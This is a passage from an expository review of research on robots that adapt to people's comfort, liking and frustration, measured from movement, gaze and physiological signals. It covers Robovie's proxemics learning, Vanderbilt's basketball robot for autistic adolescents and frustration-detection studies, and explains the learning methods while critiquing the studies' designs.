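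How well this reward works also depends heavily on what the person is supposed to be doing. In a chat, someone who walks around and looks elsewhere may well be uncomfortable or bored. But the man putting magazines on a shelf has to move and look at the shelf. With this reward, a coaching robot would lose points every time he did his exercise properly and gain them whenever he stopped to look at the robot.

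### How the robot searched for better settings

The robot had only half an hour to find good settings by trial and error. Many reinforcement learning methods explore a wide range of behaviours before they settle, which takes too long when a person has to stand in a laboratory while the robot learns. Policy gradient methods start from a reasonable policy and repeatedly adjust it in the direction that seems to raise the reward.

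The version of the learning algorithm used for Robovie came from robot football. Kohl and Stone (2004), in *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion*, had used it to make Sony's robot dog Aibo walk faster. One round of learning for Robovie went as follows.

The program made ten slightly different versions of the current settings. For each version, it randomly raised each of the six settings by one trial change, lowered it by the same amount or left it alone. The robot then performed one behaviour with each version and recorded the reward.

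Next, the program took the settings one at a time. For the social distance, it averaged the rewards separately for the trials at 115 cm, 100 cm and 85 cm. If 100 cm had the highest average, it left the distance unchanged. Otherwise it subtracted the average for 85 cm from the average for 115 cm. It did the same for the other five settings, using the same ten rewards.

The six differences together give a direction. The program scaled them to a fixed overall length and moved all the settings at once:

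new θ = θ + η × ε × a / |a|

θ is the setting, ε its trial change, a the difference in average reward for that setting, and |a| the length of the six differences taken together (the square root of the sum of their squares). η controls the step size. Suppose the average reward was 150 with the longer social distance and 90 with the shorter one, a difference of 60. For gaze, it was 160 with more looking and 80 with less, a difference of 80. The other four settings did best unchanged, so their differences are set to zero and |a| is 100. With η at 1, the social distance grows by 0.6 × 15 = 9 cm, to 109 cm, and the gaze share rises by 0.8 × 10 = 8 percentage points, to 78%, for the next round.

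Changing all six settings at once saves a lot of time, since testing them separately would take far more than ten trials. But each average is then based on only about three trials for each direction. The three distances get even less useful data, because each behaviour uses only one of them, and a handshake gives no information about the best distance for a hug.

The choice of behaviour adds noise too. Suppose that a hug makes the person walk a metre towards the robot, which lowers the score by 200 points. If one of the three trials with faster gestures happens to be a hug, their average falls by 67 points, as much as it would if gaze dropped by 13 percentage points. The robot may then slow its gestures even though their speed didn't cause the lower score. And since the program scales its steps to a fixed length, it adjusts just as much to small, accidental differences as to large, real ones.

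When Kohl and Stone trained Aibo robots to walk faster, they tried 15 versions of the walk per round and timed each one three times because single measurements were unreliable. The robots needed about three hours and just over a thousand runs to reach 291 mm per second, the fastest Aibo walk known at the time. Kohl and Stone could measure speed, which they wanted to improve, directly with a clock. Robovie tried each version of its behavior only once, had time for at most about 18 rounds, and measured the visitor's movements, which were only assumed to go along with comfort.

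The method also finds only a local optimum, meaning settings that are better than their close neighbours but not necessarily the best overall, so the result depends on where the search starts. Kohl and Stone's Aibo ended up slower, at 260 mm per second, when they started from a walk they had already tuned very finely than when they started from a rougher one. Robovie's starting values were already fairly close to what most people wanted, which was easier on participants but left little room to show that the learning had helped.

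### Half an hour in the laboratory

Fifteen laboratory employees and interns took part, six of them women. They were aged 20 to 35, mostly under 25, and a few already knew the robot. The researchers asked them to relax and behave naturally, and to stay inside an area of 4.5 by 3.5 metres where the cameras could measure their positions. Robovie then performed its behaviours in random order for about 30 minutes, adjusting its settings after every ten.

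Afterwards, the researchers asked the participants what they thought of the robot's movements, distance and gaze. To measure their preference for each of the three distances, the researchers had participants stand where they felt comfortable while the robot performed a suitable behaviour. The robot then moved closer and further away until they said the distance was no longer right, which gave a best distance and an acceptable range. For gaze, waiting time and speed, participants watched the robot perform with a low, a medium and a high value and picked the one they liked.

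This is a sensible way to ask, since standing at a distance is easier than giving it in centimetres. But the researchers still needed people to report their preferences to check whether the robot had learned them correctly, even though they had started from the idea that such preferences are hard to report.

The researchers left three of the fifteen participants out of the results, for a reason discussed below. For the remaining twelve, they averaged each setting over the last seven and a half minutes, because the method keeps adjusting them. The intimate distance ended within the acceptable range for eight people and the personal distance for seven. The social distance did so for ten or eleven people, depending on which of the researchers' accounts of the experiment is correct. Gaze came close to the preferred value for seven people, waiting time for six and speed for five.

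These counts are better for distance than for the other settings, but the acceptable ranges were wide, about 45 cm for personal distance and 75 cm for social distance. A robot that stayed at its starting value of 100 cm might also have been within many of the social ranges. Gaze, waiting time and speed each had only three possible values, so the robot would sometimes have come close by chance.

The most direct test of whether the robot had learned what people wanted was whether its settings moved closer to their stated preferences during the session. Mitsunaga and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement, but with only twelve people and good starting values, they could easily have missed a real but modest one.

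The researchers nevertheless counted the adaptation as at least partly successful for 11 of the 12. Their reasoning becomes clearer if the participants are sorted by how the settings turned out and what people said:

| Outcome | Participants |
|---|---|
| Settings close to preferences, participant satisfied | 3 |
| Some settings far from preferences, participant satisfied anyway | 2 |
| Settings close to preferences, participant dissatisfied with the distance | 1 |
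| Some settings wrong, participant dissatisfied with those | 5 |
| Adaptation failed | 1 |

"At least partial success" covers the first four rows, including five people for whom the robot got some things right and others noticeably wrong. That would be a generous standard for a finished product. Five of the twelve people were satisfied without a clear complaint, and only three of those five had settings that matched their preferences. In 2005 the researchers wrote that their experiment showed that robots could adapt to individual preferences in this way. By 2008 they wrote only that it suggested this, which fits the results better.

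The three people for whom the adaptation clearly succeeded enjoyed themselves and treated Robovie much as they would have treated a person. One of them remarked on how quickly its behaviour had improved. But those it worked well for generally said little about the settings changing, as one would hope with a robot that adjusts as unobtrusively as people do.

### When movement and comfort came apart

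The three people the researchers excluded did react to the robot, either by telling it or the researchers what they thought or through their facial expressions. But they neither moved nor turned away, however well or badly the robot behaved, so their reward gave it nothing to learn from. Excluding them makes sense for testing the learning method on people who give the expected signal, but less sense for estimating how the robot would do with the next visitor. Counting them as failures lowers the result from 11 out of 12 to 11 out of 15. Some people do not show the signal a robot needs, and these three are an early example of this general problem.

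The robot failed with the people who were most open about their opinions. They had said aloud what was wrong, but the formula did not include speech.

Participant 1 had a milder form of the same problem, behaving in almost the same way at every intimate distance the robot tried, so the rewards could not guide its choice. The intimate distance ended up outside the acceptable range, and the participant complained about it. The other settings did reasonably well, although a technical fault cut the session to 21 minutes.

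A more worrying failure occurred with participant 3, who tended to stare at the robot when its gestures were too fast. The program misread staring as comfort and raised the speed, which led to more staring and a further increase. By the end the speed was far from the preferred value, and the participant said it was wrong. More time would have made the error worse. The same participant's intimate distance fell to 15 cm, the minimum the researchers had set for safety, so a fixed limit and not the reward kept the robot from coming closer.

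Gaze can fail like this because people look at things that might hit them as well as things that please them. The 2003 experiment could not have revealed the problem, because it compared students' overall opinions with their total eye contact over ten minutes and did not vary the robot's speed to see how their gaze changed.

Two other participants' comments about the session didn't match their stated preferences. Participant 5 was happy with the robot's gaze and speed, although both had ended far from the values the participant picked afterwards. Perhaps the participant would have accepted a wider range than the test revealed, or the test was too different from the real interaction. This person also kept touching the robot during behaviours designed for a distance, such as the speech. The social distance became much shorter than for anyone else, and the participant liked the result. This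 unplanned result is the best argument in the experiment for learning from behaviour instead of programming a standard distance.

Participant 7 was the opposite case. The settings had come close to the stated preferences, and except for the social distance, the robot stood near the far end of the acceptable range, yet this person said it had been too close. This was probably because the robot had learned to gesture faster during the session, which the participant liked, while the researchers had measured the preferred distances with gestures at normal speed. People may well want more room when a robot's arms are moving quickly.

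The adaptation failed altogether for participant 9, who felt that Robovie disliked them and was forcing itself to behave normally. The researchers had noticed nothing wrong during the session and suspected that this person had not reacted to the robot in a straightforward way. They may be right, but the same explanation could excuse any failure of such a robot.

### Two simplifications and a missing comparison

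Mitsunaga and colleagues made two simplifying assumptions to keep the number of settings down to six. They assumed that one distance suited every behaviour in a group, so a handshake had the same distance as any other behaviour in the personal group. They also assumed that they could measure each preference separately, with the other settings held at a standard value. Participant 7 shows how the second assumption can fail. The first is easier to fix, by giving the handshake its own distance, but each additional setting requires more trials.

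Their test also relies on preferences staying the same for half an hour and afterwards. People who have just met a robot may want more distance than they do 20 minutes later. If so, the robot could follow someone's wishes perfectly and still appear to miss the preference the researchers measured at the end.

People's inconsistent behavior was probably the biggest obstacle to fast learning. For most participants, the settings took 15 to 20 minutes, or about ten rounds, to stabilize, and some settings had not stabilized by the end. When someone deliberately responded in the same way to the same settings, with the reward formula in mind, the robot needed only four or five rounds, and sometimes three in simulation. The algorithm therefore works when the signal is consistent, but real people shift their weight, look around and get tired of rock-paper-scissors for reasons unrelated to the robot's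 settings.

The experiment had no control group of people who met a robot that did not adapt to them, so it is impossible to tell how much of the participants' satisfaction came from the learning. They may simply have warmed to Robovie over half an hour of games. A robot that stayed at its starting values would have been a useful comparison, because it would show how many people find 50, 80 and 100 cm acceptable anyway. An even better one would have been a robot that replayed the changes it had learned with somebody else, so that its distance and speed varied just as much but not in response to the person in front of it. If people liked that robot equally well, the adaptation to their own movements could not have been what mattered. A dozen participants in each group would probably have been too few to detect a modest difference, but even a rough answer would have been informative.

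This first attempt showed that a robot could collect a reward from people's ordinary behaviour, without asking them questions, and use it to adjust six settings within half an hour. The results were good for some people. The evidence that the reward reflected comfort is much weaker, and participant 3's results are direct evidence that it sometimes did not.

### What later work took up

Later researchers mapped comfortable distances in more detail, mostly by asking people. *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* describes experiments in which robots passed people on different sides and at different distances, and people then rated their comfort. People were more comfortable when the robots were farther away, but less comfortable with robots behind them than in front, especially the humanoid one. A single personal distance, like the one Robovie learned, therefore works only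 while the robot and the person are face to face.

The robot's posture and the surroundings may matter as well. In *CALM* (2026), a humanoid walked towards seated people from 3.5 metres away with its hands up to 45 cm in front of its chest, so at the same position on the floor it could be much nearer to them, depending on its arms. Robovie's distance was measured from its forehead to the person's, which left out its arms even when it was about to hug someone. In *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work*, Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues varied the size of the room and how much people had to keep in mind while a robot approached, because earlier work had neglected such circumstances.

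Measuring comfort without asking has proved harder. Gonzalez-Santocildes, Vazquez and Eguiluz (2024), in *Adaptive Robot Behavior Based on Human Comfort Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm to change its behaviour around a person according to a comfort level. At 45 cm from the person, for instance, the arm might lose points when the comfort level was 3 out of 10 and gain them when it was 6. But the researchers typed in the comfort level themselves. *Adaptive Robot Behavior* thus shows how a robot could adapt to a comfort signal, which Robovie's algorithm already did fairly well, but leaves open how to measure comfort in real time, which is where Robovie's reward went wrong.

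Other researchers have looked for better signals in the eyes. *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024) combines pupil measurements with distance in a robot that adapts to the person working beside it. *SensHRPS* (2025) placed people at fixed distances from Ameca, a tall, very human-looking robot, to find which features of their gaze correlate with the comfort they reported. The Robovie researchers, by contrast, decided what gaze meant first and discovered the exceptions afterwards.

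Some researchers have gone back to asking people what distance they prefer, and have tried to make it less tedious. In *An Interactive Augmented Reality Interface for Personalized Proxemics Modeling* (2024), people saw a virtual robot approach them in their real surroundings and indicated when it had reached a comfortable distance. A program then used their answers to adapt a general model of distance to each person. This method avoids confusing interest with alarm and does not need a laboratory full of cameras, but unlike Robovie's, it requires the user to stop and answer.

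## Robot basketball: predicting what autistic adolescents like from heart, skin and muscle

Robovie learned nothing from three of its fifteen visitors because they neither moved nor turned away, whatever they thought of it. A robot that works with autistic children could often have the same problem. Some of them show little of what they feel, or show it in ways that other people misread, but their hearts and sweat glands might still respond.

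Nilanjan Sarkar, a mechanical engineer at Vanderbilt University, had been developing ways to estimate people's emotions from bodily responses, originally to improve how robots deal with their users. *Robots that monitor emotions of ASD children* (Salisbury, 2009) recounts that after his nephew was diagnosed with autism, he took the idea to Wendy Stone, a professor of paediatrics and an authority on autism. With the graduate students Changchun Liu and Karla Conn (later Karla Conn Welch), they published two studies in 2008. In the first, a program learned to recognise whether a player liked a computer game, felt anxious or was engaged. In the second, a robot arm moved a basketball hoop according to the program's predictions of what the player liked.

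### Why the researchers measured the body

In their 2011 chapter on this work, Welch and colleagues explain why they did not use a camera. A program that reads faces would have to interpret expressions that are unusual or hardly vary, and they found no published study that had used video to recognise autistic people's emotions automatically. Signals from the heart, skin and muscles are available all the time, even when a child's face is still and the child is silent. They also shift when a person's emotional state changes, and a computer may find patterns in them that a human observer would miss.

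This reasoning assumes that autism changes how people express emotions more than it changes how their bodies respond. The evidence is mixed, even among the studies the chapter cites in support. One has "normal physiological emotions" in its title, and another has "paradoxical autonomic response". (The autonomic nervous system controls the heart and sweat glands without deliberate effort.) In *Electrodermal Activity as a Metric of Arousal in Autistic Children*, Isralowitz, Cermak and colleagues (2026) measured skin conductance while autistic children rested before dental treatment. The level rose over the rest period in children with fewer autism traits and fell in those with more. The children may have felt differently about the wait, or their bodies may have responded differently to the same feeling, and skin conductance alone cannot show which.

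The Vanderbilt group avoided part of this difficulty by building a separate model for each person. Psychologists have long known that people's bodies respond in characteristic ways, so a situation that makes one person's heart race may make another's palms sweat. A personal model can use whichever signals change in that person.

Psychologists do not agree on a list of basic emotions, so the researchers chose liking, anxiety and engagement for practical reasons. Anxiety is common in autistic children and can affect how well they do a task. Engagement, which here meant sustained attention to an activity or person, helps them learn. A child who likes an activity may keep at it longer.

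### Anagrams and Pong

The six participants were autistic adolescents aged 13 to 16 who had each scored at least 80 on a vocabulary test with an average score of 100 (Welch, Warren and colleagues, 2009, *Adaptive Robotic Techniques in Children with Autism*). This cutoff made sense for a study with anagrams, but it excluded the people who might benefit most. About 25% to 30% of autistic people speak very little or not at all, so a robot cannot simply ask them what they like. The researchers hoped to include more of them later by using tasks with fewer words.

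Each participant came to six sessions, three with anagrams and three with Pong, an early video game in which players bat a ball back and forth. The researchers varied the difficulty to provoke different emotions. In Pong, they changed the speed of the ball and paddle and the skill of the computer opponent to make the game dull, absorbing or stressful. After each short trial, the child, a parent and an observing therapist each rated the child's liking, anxiety and engagement as high or low.

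Sensors meanwhile recorded the child's bodily responses. Welch, Lahiri and colleagues (2009), in *An Affect-Sensitive Social Interaction Paradigm Utilizing Virtual Reality Environments for Autism Intervention*, describe the measurements for the group's next project, which took over its signal processing from the first 2008 study:

| Signal | Position of the sensor | Examples of the numbers computed |
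|---|---|---|
| Electrical heartbeat | Chest | Average gap between beats, variation in the gaps |
| Pumping of the heart | Neck and torso | Delay between the electrical signal and the outflow of blood |
| Heart sounds | Chest | Strength in three bands of pitch |
| Pulse | Middle finger | Size of the pulse, time it takes to arrive from the heart |
| Skin conductance | Index and ring fingers | Average level and slope, number and height of brief peaks |
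| Muscle tension | Brow, cheek and shoulder | Average tension, its frequency, blinks |
| Skin temperature | Thumb | Average and slope |

Calculating each number required deciding what to count. For example, a brief rise in skin conductance counted as a response only if it exceeded 0.05 microsiemens and lasted more than a quarter of a second.

### From measurements to "high" or "low"

A support vector machine, a standard method for sorting cases into two groups, turned these numbers into predictions. If each trial had only two measurements, the rise in heart rate above its resting value and the number of skin conductance peaks per minute, it could be plotted as a point on a graph and marked as high or low liking according to the therapist's rating. If the two kinds of point lie in different regions, many straight lines could separate them. The support vector machine uses the line with the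 widest empty strip on either side, so that a new trial can differ somewhat from the old ones and still fall on the correct side.

The line corresponds to a score:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x's are the measurements, the w's are weights and b is a constant. The program predicts high liking if the score is positive and low liking if it is negative. Suppose the weights are 0.5 and 1 and the constant is −6. A trial in which the heart beats four times a minute faster than at rest, with six peaks per minute, has a score of 2 + 6 − 6 = 2, which predicts high liking. A trial with a rise of two beats and three peaks has a score of 1 + 3 − 6 = −2, which predicts low liking. In another child, the same measurements might accompany dislike, and the weights would then be negative.

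During training, the program looks for weights that put every "high" trial at a score of at least 1 and every "low" trial at −1 or below. The width of the empty strip is

2 / √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

so among all the weights that meet this condition, the program takes the smallest. Only the trials at the edges of the strip, the support vectors, determine where the line goes. Because real trials overlap, the program accepts some on the wrong side at a penalty, and a mathematical extension allows the boundary to curve. With dozens of measurements the graph paper has dozens of dimensions, but the principle is the same. The method can work with fairly few examples, which matters when each one takes several minutes of a teenager's time.

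On average, the models agreed with the therapist's ratings about 82.9% of the time. Adding more kinds of signal made them more accurate, although muscle tension helped less than heart and skin signals did. This is a little surprising, because liking is a matter of valence, which the facial muscles usually track better than sweating does. The participants' faces may have shown little, as the researchers had expected, or the games may have been exciting mostly when they were fun, so that measuring excitement was enough to predict liking.

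### Three ways to move a hoop

For the second study, the researchers attached a toy basketball hoop and backboard to the end of a robot arm, which moved them back and forth or up and down while the participant threw a soft ball at the hoop. The arm had three behaviours. All six adolescents played two sessions.

In one session, the robot chose its behaviours at random and used each equally often. In the other, it used a model trained on data from that player's anagram and Pong tasks. The model predicted from heart, skin and muscle measurements whether the player's liking was high or low, and the robot used this prediction as its reward. It came to favour the behaviours that had brought high predicted liking, and kept learning during the game. This formed a closed loop, and the researchers believed their experiment was the first to show the effect of one between a robot and an autistic child.

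The predictions agreed with the therapist's ratings 81.1% of the time, almost as often as in the computer games. That is a good result because the models were trained on data from people sitting at a screen, and throwing a ball speeds up the heart and tenses the shoulder whether or not the player is having fun.

In the random session, the robot's behaviour made a significant difference to the therapist's ratings of liking for five of the six players and a moderate one for the sixth. The players did not all have the same favourite, so the robot had something to learn. Welch and colleagues also pooled the six players, compared each one's most, second and least preferred behaviour, and again found significant differences. That test is less informative if the researchers ranked the behaviours by the same ratings they then compared, because ranking three averages always produces a gap between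 top and bottom, even if the differences are pure chance.

For their main comparison, the researchers tested whether liking differed between the two sessions. They used an analysis of variance, which checks whether averages differ by more than expected from the scatter in the ratings. They rejected the hypothesis of no change in liking at the 99.5% confidence level. If the robot's way of choosing had made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in fewer than one in 200 such experiments. Differences between the participants were not significant.

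The chapter gives no average rating for either session, so readers cannot tell how much more the players liked the game when the robot chose its behaviours for liking than when it chose at random. In their conference abstract, Welch, Warren and colleagues wrote only that the robot could "maintain and possibly increase" liking compared with random choice. Salisbury went further in the press account, writing that the method significantly increased the children's engagement, although the robot had selected its behaviours for liking. Salisbury also quoted Stone as being impressed that "the person reported a more positive mood", but in the chapter the reports of liking come from the therapist.

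### Session order, expectations and a better comparison

The researchers called the random session RBB1 and the affect-sensitive one RBB2, which suggests that everyone played them in that order. The chapter does not mention reversing the order for half of the players. By the second session, the players would have had practice at hitting a moving hoop, and people tend to like games more when they score. But they might also have grown tired of the game, in which case the real benefit was larger than the measured one.

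The chapter also does not report whether the therapist knew which session used the adaptive robot. Even without being told, the therapist could probably have guessed, since the adaptive robot increasingly repeated a favourite movement while the other kept switching between three. A therapist who expects a child to be happier with the adaptive robot may see more happiness in that session. The researchers could have checked for this bias by showing a second therapist videos of the players with the hoop out of view.

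A robot that chooses movements at random is also easy to beat. Any method of finding a player's favourite movement will raise the average, because a random robot spends two thirds of its time on the other two. The therapist's ratings from the first session already indicated the favourite, so a robot could have used that movement throughout the second. These participants could also have watched all three movements and pointed at the one they liked, which would take less than a minute and require no electrodes. Bodily signals would have to improve on these methods to justify the equipment, for example by revealing that a player has become bored with the favourite, or by working with children who cannot point or answer.

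Another experiment from Sarkar's laboratory, also published in 2008, used a more demanding comparison. A game adapted to the player's anxiety in one set of sessions and only to the player's performance in the other. In the anxiety-based sessions, 79% of participants were less anxious, 71% were more satisfied overall, and 64% improved more. Both versions adapted to the player, so adaptation alone cannot explain the difference. The basketball study would have been more convincing with a second adaptive robot, perhaps one that adapted to the number of baskets scored.

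### A model of the therapist

The group trained its models on the therapist's ratings and called the models "therapist-like", a phrase Welch (2009) also uses in the dissertation *Psychophysiological Analysis of Affective States in Human-Computer Interaction for Children with Autism*. The description is accurate, because the 82.9% measures how often a program could predict the therapist's ratings from the child's body signals, not how often it was right about the child.

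The researchers measured physiological signals because autistic children's feelings can be hard to see, yet they relied on someone watching the children to supply the correct answers. If a boy enjoyed a round of Pong without showing it and the therapist wrote "low", the program would learn from that mistake and repeat it the next time his body responded in the same way.

The researchers relied on the therapist's judgement because they doubted whether autistic children could describe their own emotions reliably, a doubt that fits some autistic people much better than others. Therapists' judgement also guides most autism treatment, so copying it is a natural goal for a robot meant to support a therapist. In their paper on virtual reality, Welch, Lahiri and colleagues add that the therapist's reports were more reliable in their earlier studies. But neither that paper nor the chapter gives a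 figure for how often child, parent and therapist agreed.

How often the program matches the child depends heavily on how often the therapist does. The program matches the therapist in 82.9% of trials. If its errors are unrelated to the therapist's, and the therapist and the child agree in 95% of trials, the program will match the child in about 80%. If the therapist and the child agree in only 70%, the program will match the child in about 63%, not very far above the 50% expected by chance.

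A model can in principle do better than the therapist who trained it, because random errors in the therapist's ratings and the sensor's readings partly cancel out. But it can also learn the therapist's consistent errors. A therapist who assumes that a fast ball makes children anxious will tend to write "high anxiety" whenever the ball is fast. The model can then learn to recognise the quick hand movements and raised pulse of someone playing a fast game, and could score well without detecting any anxiety.

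The group had collected the data needed to check whether the signals matched the therapist's answer or the child's when the two disagreed. If a model trained on the therapist's answers matched the child's in those trials more often than chance would explain, that would be some evidence that it had detected a feeling the therapist could not see.

Salisbury reported that the model was about as good as an experienced therapist at identifying a child's emotional state. The accuracy figures cannot support this, because the researchers calculated them by treating the therapist's ratings as always correct. To compare the model with a therapist, they would have needed to have a second therapist rate the same trials and check whether the model agreed with the first therapist as often as the second did.

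The basketball result has a similar limit. The robot maximised a prediction of the therapist's ratings, and those ratings went up. This is good evidence that the prediction was accurate enough to guide a robot, which was not guaranteed, since errors in a reward can lead a robot badly astray, as happened with Robovie's participant 3. The players' own ratings would be better evidence of whether they enjoyed the second session more.

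A robot that only reproduces a therapist's ratings could still be valuable. A therapist cannot rate a child every few minutes in every session at home, and a robot that could do so passably would free the therapist to attend to the child. Sarkar also suggested that the robot could very gradually introduce a sound or gaze that upsets a child, and back off when the child's responses change. To do this, the robot would need to detect what a good therapist would notice, but it would not need access to anything deeper.

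### Virtual people who stand too close

The group next studied social situations, which are closer to what therapy is for. It recruited seven autistic adolescents aged 13 to 17 and seven others matched on age, gender and verbal ability. Virtual people on a screen told them personal stories from an apparent distance of 1.5 or 4.5 feet (about 46 or 137 cm). The virtual people were designed to look at the participant 0%, 30%, 70% or 100% of the time. Distance and gaze were also the main settings Robovie had tried to learn, but here the researchers fixed them in advance and recorded how participants responded.

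On a nine-point scale, the therapist rated the autistic group slightly more anxious (an average of 4.9 against 4.4) and slightly less engaged (4.7 against 5.1). These differences are small relative to the ratings' standard deviations of about 1.5. The researchers examined 53 physiological measures and found significant changes in all four kinds of signal (heart, skin conductance, muscle and temperature), using a confidence level of 90%. At that level, about five of 53 comparisons would appear significant even if nothing had changed, so the study only weakly supports any single measure.

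This experiment detected people's responses but did not adapt to them. The virtual people did not step back when someone's pulse rose, although the group planned a version in which they would. Later work on a driving simulator for autistic teenagers again used a therapist's ratings for its models and left adaptation for the future.

### More children, less data from each

Each child's model must be trained on many rated trials from that child, and six sessions of games are a lot to ask before a robot can be useful. Later researchers tried to reduce the amount of data needed from each child by combining it with data from many other children.

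In *Personalized machine learning for robot perception of affect and engagement* (2018), Rudovic, Lee and colleagues analysed recordings of robot therapy sessions with 35 autistic children aged 3 to 13 in Japan and Serbia. Their program used video, sound and physiological signals. It started from what the children had in common and then adapted to each one, using background information such as culture and scores from behavioural assessments. Its estimates of valence, arousal and engagement had an average agreement of about 60% with human experts' ratings, better than a program that treated all children alike. That figure is an intraclass correlation, which compares ratings on a continuous scale, so it is not directly comparable with Vanderbilt's 82.9%. The program only analysed recordings, and the robot did not act on its estimates.

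Shi, Groechel and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Personalized Affect-Aware Socially Assistive Robot Tutors*, used the same approach in family homes, recording only four children but over 19 sessions with a robot tutor. Their program also used data from the other children while giving the individual's own data a special role, and it outperformed both a general model and one that had only the individual's data. Two trained human annotators agreed on whether arousal was high or low in 83% of cases, and on valence in 81%. A program that matches one of them about 80% of the time may therefore be close to the best that such labels allow. This study, too, only tested detection, with adaptive tutors as the eventual aim.

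Personal models can also go out of date. Skin conductance reacts more strongly in children than in adults, probably because children's autonomic nervous systems are still maturing. A model trained on a 13-year-old may therefore need new data by the time its user is 16. *Atypical modulation of electrodermal reactivity* notes that nobody had yet studied how these reactions differ with age among autistic people.

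### A hug from a robot

Recent studies have continued to record body signals. *Using Physiological Signals and Machine Learning Algorithms to Measure Attentiveness* (Welch, Pennington and colleagues, 2023) aimed to measure how attentive two autistic children were while a robot helped to teach them social skills. Again, the study only took measurements and did not use them to adjust the robot's behavior.

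In *Physiological Response in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder (ASD)*, thirteen autistic children did a series of tasks with Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, while wearable devices recorded their skin conductance and the variation in their heartbeat. The children responded most strongly when the robot hugged them, particularly those who were younger, were restless or had more severe autism. The researchers interpreted the responses as signs of emotional dysregulation, or difficulty controlling emotions, and left developing a robot that adapts to these responses for future research.

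The interpretation goes further than the signals allow. They indicate arousal, which might rise during a hug because the child finds it frightening, delightful or new. Movement and pressure could also affect the recordings. A robot that ended every hug as soon as skin conductance rose would rightly let go of a frightened child, but it would also let go of a child who was enjoying the hug. The Vanderbilt models at least had labels for liking and anxiety to help them tell these reactions apart.

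Most researchers who study children and robots now rely on what a camera can see. Of the roughly 105 studies covered by *Affective Computing Approaches in Child–Robot Interaction*, 72 used body movement, gesture or posture and 68 used the face. Sarkar's group had considered these signs too unreliable in autistic children. Convenience is one likely reason researchers use them. None of the Vanderbilt participants objected to the sensors, but some autistic participants in other studies did not like wearing them, and a camera requires no cooperation.

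Few of these systems have progressed as far as the basketball robot. According to the review *Automatic Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism*, most studies were conceptual or confined to the laboratory, and treated therapy as a future application. In their guidelines for using emotion recognition with robots in autism therapy, Wrobel, Bartl-Pokorny and colleagues (2026) write that reliable and robust methods for autistic children do not exist yet. One obstacle they list is that even qualified therapists struggle to determine what these children feel. In their own sessions with the robot Kaspar, held in four countries, a person controlled the robot's responses.

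## Detecting frustration and the wish to stop

Frustration looks like a more useful signal for a robot than arousal alone, because it has a typical cause. In *The Role of Frustration in Human–Robot Interaction*, Weidemann and Rußwinkel (2021) asked participants what frustration meant to them, and most answers were about disappointed expectations or failing to reach a goal despite repeated attempts. If a robot detected that the man at the magazine shelf was frustrated, it could infer that something was blocking his progress and offer help before he gave up.

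As with tension, though, the robot would not know the cause. The shelf may be too high, the robot may keep interrupting him, the electrodes on his fingers may make it hard to grip a magazine, or he may be waiting for a phone call that doesn't come. A lower shelf would help only in the first case. Even when the exercise causes the frustration, making it easier may be a mistake, since some frustration is normal when relearning a movement.

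Researchers often get around this problem by causing the frustration themselves. *Frustrating the User On Purpose* reports an early experiment in which Scheirer, Fernandez and colleagues deliberately frustrated computer users. Using skin conductance and the pulse of blood through the vessels, their program could tell periods of likely frustration from smooth ones 67.4% of the time. The frustration was only "likely" because the researchers knew when they had given people a reason to be frustrated, but not whether people actually were.

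### The wire puzzle

In *Investigating implicit cues for user state estimation in human-robot interaction*, Mower, Feil-Seifer and colleagues (2007) wanted a robot to detect when someone was losing interest. At the University of Southern California, they had people play a wire puzzle game moderated by a physical or simulated robot, whose personality also varied. Sensors recorded the players' skin conductance and temperature.

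The researchers cut the recordings into segments and classified them with a method called k-nearest neighbours. The program stores segments whose labels it already knows. When it gets a new one, it looks for the k stored segments that resemble it most and takes a majority vote among their labels. With only two measurements, conductance c and temperature t, a common way to calculate how much two segments differ is

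d = √((c₁ − c₂)² + (t₁ − t₂)²)

which is the ordinary distance between two points on a graph. If k is 3, and the three closest points are "late", "late" and "early", the program classifies the new segment as "late". The support vector machine of the basketball study reduces its examples to a boundary, whereas this method keeps them all and looks them up each time. The units matter, because a measurement with a wide range of values can drown out one with a narrow range, so programmers usually rescale the measurements first.

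The program classified each segment by its position within the trial, meaning how far the game had progressed when the sensors recorded it, and was right 84.73% of the time. Mower and colleagues treated this position as a stand-in for the player's engagement. In another version of the abstract, they reported 83.87% accuracy in classifying segments by both position and trial number, and described the result as an estimate of how likely the user was to quit.

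Both labels record when the sensors took a reading, not whether the player wanted to quit. The claim about quitting is most plausible if players ended the trials themselves because they had had enough, since late readings would then come shortly before they gave up. But a trial also ends when a player solves the puzzle, probably in a much better mood. Skin readings also change over time for reasons unrelated to wanting to quit, such as sweat collecting under an electrode, so a program might recognise the late part of a game even when the player wants to continue.

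The result is harder to dismiss because the trials varied in length. Two minutes could be near the end of one game and near the beginning of another, so elapsed time alone could not have given the position exactly. However, readings taken a few seconds apart in the same game are nearly identical, so a nearest-neighbour program will score well if it has already stored the segments just before and after the one it is classifying. A fair test has to keep whole trials or, better still, whole people out of the training data. The accuracy also has to be compared with chance, which is 50% for two equally common positions and 33% for three.

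To find out whether the signals predict quitting, researchers could compare people at the same point in the game. Suppose twenty people are still playing after five minutes, and four of them quit during the sixth. If the skin signals of those four already differed from those of the other sixteen in the fifth minute, the signals provided information about quitting that elapsed time did not.

Another option is to choose a label closer to the wish to stop. *Toward Better Understanding of Engagement in Multiparty Spoken Interaction with Children* defines engagement as willingness to continue the interaction. With this definition, observers agreed better when judging children playing a game in pairs. The label is still an observer's opinion of whether the child wants to continue.

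Mower and colleagues left adaptation to future experiments, in which a robot would use the estimate to win back a player's interest. At the same laboratory, Tapus and Matarić (2007), in *Socially Assistive Robots*, planned to use skin conductance and temperature in a robot that coaches stroke patients. Their robot learned by a method much like Robovie's, but they defined its goal as the number of repetitions or the time the patient kept exercising. Exercise time is a crude measure of the wish to continue, but it doesn't require guessing how the patient feels.

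### Laughing at a clumsy robot

Weidemann and Rußwinkel compared frustrated and unfrustrated people directly. They had 30 adults, aged 18 to 35, hand coloured balls to two robots in turn, the humanoid Pepper and a robotic arm called Panda. Each robot was supposed to drop the ball into the basket of the same colour, but it did so only after the right word or gesture, which the participants had to discover by trial and error. A hidden experimenter controlled both robots. The robots made mistakes in nine of the eleven rounds for one group and in two for the other. The gripper either stayed open, stayed closed, or dropped the ball in the wrong place.

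The groups' questionnaire answers differed clearly. After each robot, the group with many errors rated its frustration about 32 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100. It also rated its sense of control lower on a six-point scale, by 1.0 point after the first robot and 1.5 points after the second.

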